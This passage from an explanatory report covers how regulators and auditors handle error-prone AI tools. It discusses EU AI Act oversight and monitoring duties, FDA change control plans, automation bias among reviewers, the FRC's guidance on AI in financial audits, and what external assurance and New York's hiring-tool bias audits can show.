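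Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but gives no figure. The provider must include the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it in the instructions for use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups of people. If these rules applied to the summarising tool in the earlier example, reporting only the average error rate of 2% would probably not be enough, because the rate was 8% for people who gave their statements in a second language.

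Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

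When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, under a written monitoring plan. Deployers may supply some of the data, but they often don't know the correct answers either. A lender, for example, doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

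In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It also now allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data would be insufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require these providers and deployers to run such checks.

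### When the EU rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
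| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's rules defining those systems have been postponed. Although Article 72 itself was not postponed, it should therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

Except for those intended for public authorities, systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, so a company could first sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell it unchanged in 2031. If the tool became less accurate because applicants had changed, it would remain exempt, since this kind of drift doesn't change its design. Replacing the underlying model to fix the problem might end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason not to update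 the tool.

### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes a device, and this could delay the retraining that drift calls for. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans, which it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, recommends three parts:

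1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria set in advance and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

The feeding-tube model described earlier performed worse on X-rays from another manufacturer's machines. A plan for such a model could allow its manufacturer to retrain it on images from new machines. The manufacturer could then release the new version without another FDA review, but only if that version reached a stated sensitivity on those images and did no worse on the old ones.

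The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, but a hospital can cause drift by buying new machines without telling anyone. Detecting that drift requires monitoring the device in use. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but a gradual fall in accuracy may never produce an event that anyone traces to the software. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring the performance of AI devices. That September, it asked the public for practical ways to measure performance and detect drift in use.

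### Who must counter automation bias

The EU AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls only some of its causes, such as screen design and instructions. The deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and working conditions. A warning on the screen will not help a reviewer who has only half the time each summary needs.

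Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias they control. This reading is sensible, but courts will have little chance to test it before the requirements apply. A separate duty to promote staff knowledge of AI already applies, but the European Union weakened it in the 2026 amendments. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

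Automation bias is also hard to prove. A single wrong approval is weak evidence, because attentive reviewers make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the reviewer was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. A reviewer who accepts the result may have used good judgement or simply trusted the tool.

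A provider could try to meet its duty by telling reviewers to doubt every output. Reviewers might then reject more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier would instead like the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases, and would hold both providers and deployers responsible. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment would provide the best evidence, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, though it could not measure how many errors a particular team misses.

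### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two main flaws. People often cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by making them seem safe. Green proposes requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the proposal before the agency adopts it.

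The EDPS similarly criticises organisations that treat human oversight as a "safety net" for defective systems. Such organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes. Some harm also happens before any review, for instance when police arrest someone a system has wrongly identified and release them only after an officer checks the match.

Reviewers may have formal authority that they cannot use effectively in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records to identify supposed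 overpayments. Staff were meant to review the resulting debt notices, but many did not do so properly, and managers set targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

On paper, Article 9 of the EU Act answers part of this criticism by requiring providers to reduce risks through design before they rely on other controls. But whether providers judge the residual risk acceptable still depends on how well they expect reviewers to perform. In the earlier example, twice as many bad summaries remained when reviewers caught 20% of the errors that the automated check missed as when they caught 60%. A provider that assumed 60% without testing it could therefore accept twice the risk it intended.

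Whether the strict rules apply at all can also depend on assumptions about reviewers. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk. One exemption covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier note that the reviewer may still rely too heavily on the system, and that no authority has to approve the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale.

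### Accountability, appeal and the power to stop

Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to accept some human mistakes so that people still make the decisions. A person can also be asked to give reasons for a decision and answer for it. This is fair only if the person had the time and authority to decide differently. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats for failures the organisation caused.

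Appeals can reveal errors that routine review misses, because the person affected may know facts that the system and its reviewer lacked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In many cases where it allows them, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. A decision may fall under these rules even if an employee signs it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in a lender's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision.

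Appeals are little use to people who don't know anything went wrong, such as a woman who never sees the care summary that left out her medical needs.

The power to stop a system can matter more than the power to correct single outputs. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's grades within days, after public protests. Correcting grades one at a time would have left the method in place, and someone checking a single student's grade could not have seen that the algorithm disproportionately affected disadvantaged students. The authority to suspend a system is therefore most useful to people who see monitoring results for all its decisions.

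## How do financial auditors rely on AI tools that can be wrong?

Financial auditors have long approved companies' accounts without checking every transaction, so they have to decide how much risk of missing something serious to accept. By the same reasoning, they can use an AI tool that makes mistakes, as long as the rest of the audit makes up for them. To apply this reasoning properly, a firm needs to know how much the tool misses. But when the UK regulator reviewed the six largest firms, none was formally measuring how such tools affected audit quality.

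### Reasonable assurance and audit risk

An audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is an error or a deliberate falsehood, and it is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If a company reports a profit of £20 million, overstating revenue by £5,000 would probably not be material, but overstating it by £5 million would. Auditors cannot be certain because they test samples, accounts contain estimates about the future, and people who commit fraud may forge the evidence.

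Auditors describe the chance of failure with the audit risk model:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts are materially misstated and the auditor approves them anyway. The risk of material misstatement exists before the audit begins and depends on the company's business and controls. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement. Auditors can only assess the risk of misstatement, but they can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

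If the risk of misstatement is 50% and the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, the procedures can miss no more than 10% of misstatements. In 100 such audits, 50 sets of accounts would be misstated, and the auditors would find 45 of them and miss five. Of the 55 audits that found nothing, 9% would have missed a misstatement. Firms often use categories such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages.

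Conventional audit procedures also miss many misstatements. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 sales contracts are misstated and the auditor picks 25 contracts at random. The sample has a 60% chance of including none of the 20. A tool that checks all 1,000 contracts could miss fewer misstatements, even if it misclassifies some contracts.

### Three risks in the FRC's guidance

The FRC's March 2026 guidance applies this reasoning to generative and agentic AI. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC wrote it for the central teams that develop tools and methods at audit firms, and identifies three risks to audit quality:

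- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it. For example, a tool may look for leases in a set of contracts and summarise the relevant clauses. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the instructions don't meet auditing standards. A tool might score every transaction, yet provide weaker evidence about each one than a person would get by inspecting it. A method that treated each score as a full test would overstate the evidence.

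The guidance divides the deficient outputs of language models into five types. The table gives invented examples of how a summary of a company's board minutes could go wrong. In the examples, the minutes record that a supplier has made a legal claim against the company, and that the company's lawyers expect the claim to fail.

| Deficiency | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The company settled the claim for £2 million. |
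| Omission | Nothing about the claim. |
| Distortion | The claim has no chance of success. |
| Faulty reasoning | The lawyers expect the claim to fail, so the company faces no legal risks. |
| Inconsistency | The supplier is suing the company in one paragraph, and the company is suing the supplier in another. |

The FRC uses "hallucination" only for fabricated information. Under the broader definition given earlier, the distortion and the faulty reasoning would count too.

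Some deficient outputs are the user's fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The tool may then overrate the controls as a whole. In another, the auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its outdated facts lead the tool to leave out something important.

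Tools that work in several steps can also lose or distort information between steps, even if each component works as intended. If each of five steps lost 2% of the relevant details, about 10% would be gone by the end.

### Four kinds of mitigation

The FRC groups ways to reduce the risk of deficient output into four categories. The first is system design: developers can split a complex task into simpler ones, make the model cite its sources, give it a calculator for sums, or have a second model review its work.

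Certification is how an audit firm approves a tool for a particular use. The firm tests the tool on ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. Suppliers of language models may not disclose their training data, so the firm usually can't inspect it and has to rely more on testing the model's outputs.

Staff education and governance cover when and how auditors may use the tool. A firm might allow only prompts that specialists have written and tested. The last category is human review of finished outputs and, for agentic tools, oversight at set points while the tool is working.

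An audit firm can do less testing, training or human review if it does more of the others. If a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to the outputs they will get, and the review may need to be more thorough. The FRC made a similar trade-off when it published its guidance. It used an AI tool to convert the document into a web page without any human checking, and added a warning that readers should rely on the official PDF.

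Firms may overestimate the value of review in these trade-offs. The guidance repeatedly warns of automation bias and suggests tighter control over a tool's use if reviewers may not reliably spot its errors. But it doesn't recommend that firms measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Professionals in experiments often accepted wrong answers from AI, so a firm should find out how well its auditors catch errors before it relaxes its testing on the grounds that they will check the output.

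### Accepting more faulty outputs

The FRC would let a firm tolerate more deficient outputs from an AI tool if the expected audit risk were still lower than with other procedures. This is possible if the AI procedure is much more effective than the alternatives when it works.

An invented example shows what the comparison involves. Suppose a firm's existing procedure finds 60% of material misstatements. A new AI procedure finds 95% when the tool's output is sound and 20% when it is deficient. If 10% of outputs are deficient, the new procedure finds:

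0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

The AI procedure lowers detection risk from 40% to 12.5%, even though the tool is wrong one time in ten. It would remain better than the existing procedure until about 47% of outputs were deficient. But if the existing procedure already found 90% of misstatements, the AI procedure would be worse once more than about 7% of outputs were deficient. The firm therefore can't judge the tool without knowing how well its existing procedure works, which it may never have measured.

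Expected detection risk is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures cluster. Individual auditors who misread contracts are likely to make different mistakes on different audits. But if a firm uses one tool on hundreds of audits and the tool misreads a common clause, it may make the same mistake for every client whose contracts contain that clause. Of two procedures with the same expected detection risk, one could therefore produce a few scattered failures and the other many in the same year.

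### Reading the minutes but not every contract

The guidance describes two hypothetical tools that rely on people to very different degrees. One summarises board minutes, which auditors read to understand a company and identify where its accounts might be wrong. The tool summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the period, and combines the results.

The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate, and must look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary is surprising or affects the risk assessment. This limits the time saved, but the tool can direct attention to the most relevant parts of the minutes and may help the auditor notice something they would have missed. In the example, the firm considered whether a more complex tool could replace reading the minutes. It decided that current models might not be consistent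 enough, and that having a person read the minutes was more efficient.

The other tool chooses which sales contracts the auditor will test. It works as follows:

1. Software divides each contract into numbered passages.
2. A language model extracts content that may indicate a risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. Some of this is unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit.
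3. The model evaluates content that requires judgement, such as whether a payment that depends on later events is too uncertain to count as revenue yet.
4. Software adds up the risk indicators to give each contract a score.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

Nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor only considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and answers the questions that the tool passes on because the model's confidence is low.

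A small mistake by the model can remove a contract from the audit sample. Suppose a refund clause adds two points to a contract's score, an uncertain payment adds three, and the auditor tests contracts that score more than four. A contract with both scores five. If the model overlooks the refund clause, the score drops to three and the auditor may never open the contract.

The firm therefore has to rely more on testing before release for the contract tool. Suppose the minutes contain 100 important facts and tests suggest that the summarising tool omits ten of them. If auditors notice 70% of omissions when they read the minutes, they miss three facts. If the tests were too easy and the tool actually omits 20, the auditors miss six, three more than the firm expected. With the contract tool, auditors don't review each contract, so they have no similar chance to catch what it overlooks. If the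 firm expects it to overlook ten risky contracts in every 100 and it overlooks 20, all ten extra contracts go untested unless another procedure happens to cover them.

The FRC reasons that, because people do not review each classification, the tool's performance in tests is a good proxy for its performance in use. This holds only if a client's contracts resemble the test contracts, so the firm in the example tests the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology. The firm also sets criteria for when auditors may use the tool.

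Drift could still make the test results outdated, and the auditor would be unlikely to notice. As with insurance claims that a fraud model fails to flag, nobody opens a misstated contract that the tool leaves out. The FRC tells auditors to watch for signs of trouble in the unselected contracts while testing the selected ones, but this is weak protection.

Testing a random sample of the unselected contracts would provide more direct evidence, but only about common errors. If an auditor tested 60 of 900 unselected contracts and found no misstatements, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the misstatement rate at about 5%, or 45 contracts.

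### How much further work does a tool require?

The audit risk model can show how much other work an auditor needs to do when using an imperfect tool. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity any material misstatement is in a single contract.

Suppose the risk of misstatement is 50%. The tool selects 80% of misstated contracts for testing, and the auditor's tests expose the misstatement in 95% of those. Together they find 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of misstatements. Detection risk is the 24% they miss, so audit risk is 50% × 24%, or 12%, which is above the 5% target.

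An audit risk of 12% is more than twice the 5% target, so the auditor needs another procedure, such as comparing the recorded revenue with payments from customers. To reduce the risk to 5%, this procedure must miss no more than 5/12, or about 42%, of the misstatements that the contract tests missed.

Even so, the tool may be far better than random selection. If the tool chose 100 of 1,000 contracts, a random sample of the same size would have a 10% chance of including the misstated one, which would leave audit risk at about 45%. But auditors often select contracts by risk already, so a fair test would compare the tool with their current method. The FRC's example includes such a comparison.

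The amount of further work depends heavily on the tool's sensitivity:

| Misstated contracts the tool selects | Detection risk | Audit risk before further work | Most that further work may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% | 7% | 69% |
| 80% | 24% | 12% | 42% |
| 71% | 33% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 26% | 19% |

A firm could raise the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 90% by lowering the score threshold, but the auditor would then have to test more contracts. The 71% row shows the effect of uncertainty in the firm's own tests. If the firm tried the tool on 100 contracts it knew were misstated and the tool selected 80, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 71% to 87%. A cautious firm would plan for the lower figure. Even 100 known misstatements may be hard to find, since companies seldom have that many, and invented ones may be easier for the tool to detect than real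 ones.

The further procedure must also be effective at detecting the misstatements that the tool misses. Suppose the procedure misses 42% of all misstatements. If it relies on the same language model to read the contracts, it might miss 70% of the misstatements that got past the contract tests. Audit risk would then be 12% × 70%, or 8.4%, well above the target.

The client's use of AI could create the same problem. If a company uses a language model to decide when to record revenue, and its auditor uses a similar model to look for mistakes, both models may misread the same clause. A tool that selects 80% of the contracts that people got wrong might select only 50% of those that a similar model got wrong, as in the bottom row of the table.

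It therefore makes sense for auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for US accountants, recommends this in a practice aid with one part on the company's use of AI and another on the auditor's (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

### What the largest UK firms were measuring

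Before it issued this guidance, the FRC examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025), published that June, covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. It looked at tools that assess risk or gather audit evidence, none of which used generative AI. When the firms supplied their information in 2024, they used generative AI only for chatbots and other aids to audit teams, which the review did not cover.

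All six firms tested tools before releasing them widely, but they did much less afterwards. When they did monitor tools, they usually counted how many audit teams used them, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets, which shows only how popular a tool is. No firm formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

Other controls had gaps too. Firms generally relied on the person responsible for a tool to notice when a change meant it needed recertification. Two firms asked those people to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one recertified every tool at least every three years. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, though others covered them in training and guidance. Some older tools had never been formally certified.

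The firms told the FRC that they were working on ways to monitor AI's effect on audit quality and planned to adapt certification for AI. Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, called that effect "a subjective matter" in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality*. She said that KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools with a range of indicators and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI tools. Monitoring adoption doesn't answer the FRC's question about quality, because a tool that every auditor uses could still be making audits worse.

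Jefferis has a point that audit quality is hard to measure. A missed misstatement may take years to emerge, if it ever does, so firms seldom have a ground truth. Regulators' inspections offer a partial substitute. According to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*, regulators are working with the largest international networks of firms to reduce the share of inspected listed-company audits with findings from 32% in 2023 to 24% by the end of 2027.

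Inspection results would be a slow way to judge a single tool. Suppose a tool reduced the share of audits with findings from 32% to 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level, a firm would need about 490 inspected audits that used the tool and 490 that didn't. The two groups might also differ because teams may adopt a tool sooner for clients with tidy electronic records.

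A firm could learn more by running the old and new procedures on the same audits and comparing what each finds. Some firms can already do this. According to the FRC's 2026 guidance, when firms release a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often carry out the usual procedures in full as well. Recording every problem that only one procedure found would give the firm much of the evidence it needs to decide whether the tool's errors are tolerable, but would not reveal misstatements that both procedures missed.

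### International guidance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets auditing standards that many countries use. Its standards already require audit firms to manage the quality of their technology, both across the firm (ISQM 1) and in individual audits (ISA 220). The board held roundtables with 243 participants on how these standards apply to AI. Participants considered them a strong foundation but wanted more practical clarity and more consistency in how firms and regulators interpret them (IAASB, 2026).

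The board responded with guides instead of new rules. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* published an introduction and the first of four guides on 11 November 2026. Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes the stages of its life, and sets out the responsibilities of firms and audit teams and how firms can assess the risks. The board expects to publish the rest in 2027, subject to its approval:

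| Guide | Subject | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Firm-level quality management before deployment | January or February |
| 3 | Use and oversight on individual audits | April or May |
| 4 | Monitoring and fixing problems after deployment | July or August |

The guides follow the order of a tool's life, so guidance on monitoring will arrive last, although the FRC found the largest firms weakest in this area. Firms are not waiting for the full set, and a week after Guide 1 appeared, Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* on a new KPMG platform designed around AI. ISQM 1 already applies to such tools, so firms can't leave them unmonitored just because the monitoring guide is missing. Even when complete, the guides will not create new requirements.

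Binding changes may come from a separate project. In August 2026, the IAASB proposed revising three auditing standards, with comments due by 15 December (Cohn, 2026, *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*). The standards cover how auditors respond to the risks they identify, what counts as audit evidence, and analytical procedures, such as comparing a company's revenue with what its past results would suggest. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* explains that the revisions address automated tools and the growing volume and variety of information available to auditors.

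The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which has members in 56 jurisdictions, published a report on audit technology in 2026. The South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026) summarises it as favouring a "human-led approach", in which technology deepens auditors' analysis and critical thinking. The report warns that auditors may rely too much on a tool's output without challenging it, and encourages firms to govern these risks formally.

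IFIAR (2026) offers little evidence on how well the tools work. It says its observations are based on information that others shared with it and are not a comprehensive assessment of the tools or their effectiveness. For its previous report, in 2025, IFIAR drew on discussions with the largest networks of audit firms and on a survey of regulators' inspection findings. Firms that don't measure how a tool affects audit quality can't report that effect to regulators.

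The term "human-led approach" also does not specify how much people should check. Both of the FRC's hypothetical tools could qualify, although one has an auditor read every page of the minutes and the other selects which contracts an auditor will open. At IFIAR's annual meeting in Paris in April 2026, many participants argued that auditors must make the final judgement and take responsibility for it, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). A panel of regulators added that greater use of technology makes it more important to be clear about who is responsible for judgement and supervision.

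The partner who signs the audit opinion is responsible for a misstated contract that the contract tool left out, but may not know how often the tool misses contracts. In the FRC's example, the firm keeps most of the tool's documentation centrally, including evidence of how it performed in tests. Unless the central team tells the partner the tool's miss rate, or accounts for it when setting how much further work the firm requires, the partner cannot tell whether the rest of the audit is enough.

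## What can an external audit of an AI system attest?

An operator can hire an outside auditor to examine an AI system so that customers, regulators and the people it affects don't have to take the operator's word for how well it works. The auditor can attest that a specific claim about the system was fairly stated, such as its error rate on a defined task over a stated period, but not that the system will never make a mistake. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but few employers have published one, partly because they decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

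### What an assurance engagement needs

Accountants can audit an AI system under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, such as greenhouse gas emissions. Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party is accountable for the subject being examined, the auditor (called the "practitioner" in the standard) gathers evidence, and the intended users rely on the auditor's report. For an AI tool, the responsible party might be the operator, and the intended users might be the operator's customers.

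Usually the operator measures its tool against a set of criteria and publishes the result, and the auditor concludes whether that result is materially misstated. The auditor's conclusion is about the operator's statement, not the quality of the tool, so an operator that truthfully reports material errors in 30% of the tool's summaries can receive a clean opinion.

The auditor may accept the engagement only if they expect to find enough evidence and have established that the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral and understandable. They are also reliable, meaning that different auditors would get reasonably consistent results from them. If the operator cannot fix unsuitable criteria, the auditor must decline the engagement unless a law requires them to accept it.

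The auditor also needs to know enough about AI to take responsibility for the conclusion. An outside expert can help, but the auditor remains solely responsible. The IAASB's (2026) amended rules on using such experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor giving reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, states a positive opinion that the operator's statement is fair in all material respects. An auditor giving limited assurance does less work and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The auditor must also state in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

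The difference between limited and reasonable assurance can affect whether an audit detects a false claim. Suppose an operator claims that fewer than 1% of its summaries contain a material error, but the true rate is 2%. An auditor who checks 30 random summaries has a 55% chance of finding no errors, and could then truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention to suggest the claim was false. An auditor who checks 300 has only a 0.2% chance of finding none. ISAE 3000 sets no sample size for either level of assurance, but it requires limited assurance to be "meaningful", and 30 checks would be hard to defend for this claim.

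The same rules on criteria apply to limited and reasonable assurance, so a vague claim is unacceptable under either. An auditor also may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence turned out to be too weak.

### Claims that an auditor can test

ISAE 3000 rules out vague descriptions as criteria. "The tool does not hallucinate" is too vague because definitions of hallucination differ, so auditors could disagree about what counts as one. Even with an agreed definition, no sample could show that the error rate is zero. "The tool is unbiased" has a similar problem, since a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

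An operator can turn such claims into testable ones by stating the task, the period, the measure and the limit:

| Vague claim | Version an auditor could test |
|---|---|
| The tool does not hallucinate. | In October, no more than 3% of summaries contained a material statement that the source document did not support, as judged by two trained reviewers. |
| The tool is unbiased. | From January to June, the tool selected women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. |
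| People check every output. | In October, a reviewer approved every summary before release, and reviewers caught at least 70% of planted errors. |

Testing the claim about unsupported statements would require a fairly large sample. If 1,200 random summaries contained 24 such errors, the result would just support the limit. At ten minutes per summary, the checks would take 200 hours, or 400 reviewer hours if two people checked every summary.

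A precise claim can still mislead. The 3% limit does not cover omissions, so it would be incomplete for doctors who rely on a summary to mention every drug. An average could also hide a higher error rate for one group of people. Under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce misleading information, so an auditor should object to a measure that leaves out the errors users care about most.

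### Management systems, controls and measured performance

Large accounting firms, including PwC, now sell assurance on AI. An auditor may examine how an organisation manages AI, how particular controls operate, or how the system performs. Each supports a different conclusion about errors, so readers need to know which the auditor examined before relying on the report.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which covers how it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. Certification bodies audit organisations against it and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate. Two operators whose tools get 2% and 10% of summaries wrong could both hold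 a certificate if each followed an adequate process for assessing and treating its risks.

An auditor can test whether particular controls operated as designed throughout a period, for instance whether a reviewer approved every summary from January to June. The results are better evidence than a written policy, but a control can operate as designed and still catch few errors. An auditor who tested only whether the reviews took place would reach the same conclusion whether reviewers caught 60% of the errors or 20%.

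Only an audit of measured performance supports a statement about the error rate. That statement applies only to the version, task and period the auditor tested, and it is no more accurate than the ground truth used to identify errors.

For most operators, a combination would be more useful than any one of these. Measured performance shows how often the tool was wrong, and evidence about controls gives some reason to expect that the operator will notice if the tool gets worse.

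### How long a result lasts

An auditor has no duty under ISAE 3000 to keep testing after signing a report. For reports on an organisation's controls, the standard suggests warning readers that past effectiveness is not relevant to future periods, because conditions may change or people may stop following the rules.

AI systems can change especially quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

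For the summarising tool, those assumptions could include the model version, its settings and instructions, and the mix of documents. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, an annual report might describe the version in use for only a quarter of the year. Testing the model's word probabilities could reveal the replacement, and the report would then cease to be valid. The operator would still need people to check fresh samples in case the correct answers had changed.

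### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of compulsory bias audits so far. The city passed it in 2021 and it took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use a covered tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

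The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it compares scoring rates instead. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. US employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a difference deserves investigation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with this law, although other discrimination laws apply.

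The ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses well. With enough applicants, a lottery would score close to 1, and so would the hypothetical hiring tool described earlier, which selected men and women at the same rate but rejected a larger share of capable women than of capable men. The required audit also does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

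An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers that use the same supplier's tool, as long as it contributes its own data. The published ratio may then differ from the ratio for its own applicants. If a tool's ratio for women is 0.7 at one employer and about 1 at nine others of similar size, the pooled figure could reassure applicants at all ten.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave many other choices to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors' reports on the same tool could therefore be hard to compare.

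### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

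These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool in different ways, and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

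The test for coverage also depends on employers knowing how much a tool influences their staff. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants made the final choice but copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. An employer could sincerely describe such a tool as one factor among many and conclude that it needs no audit.

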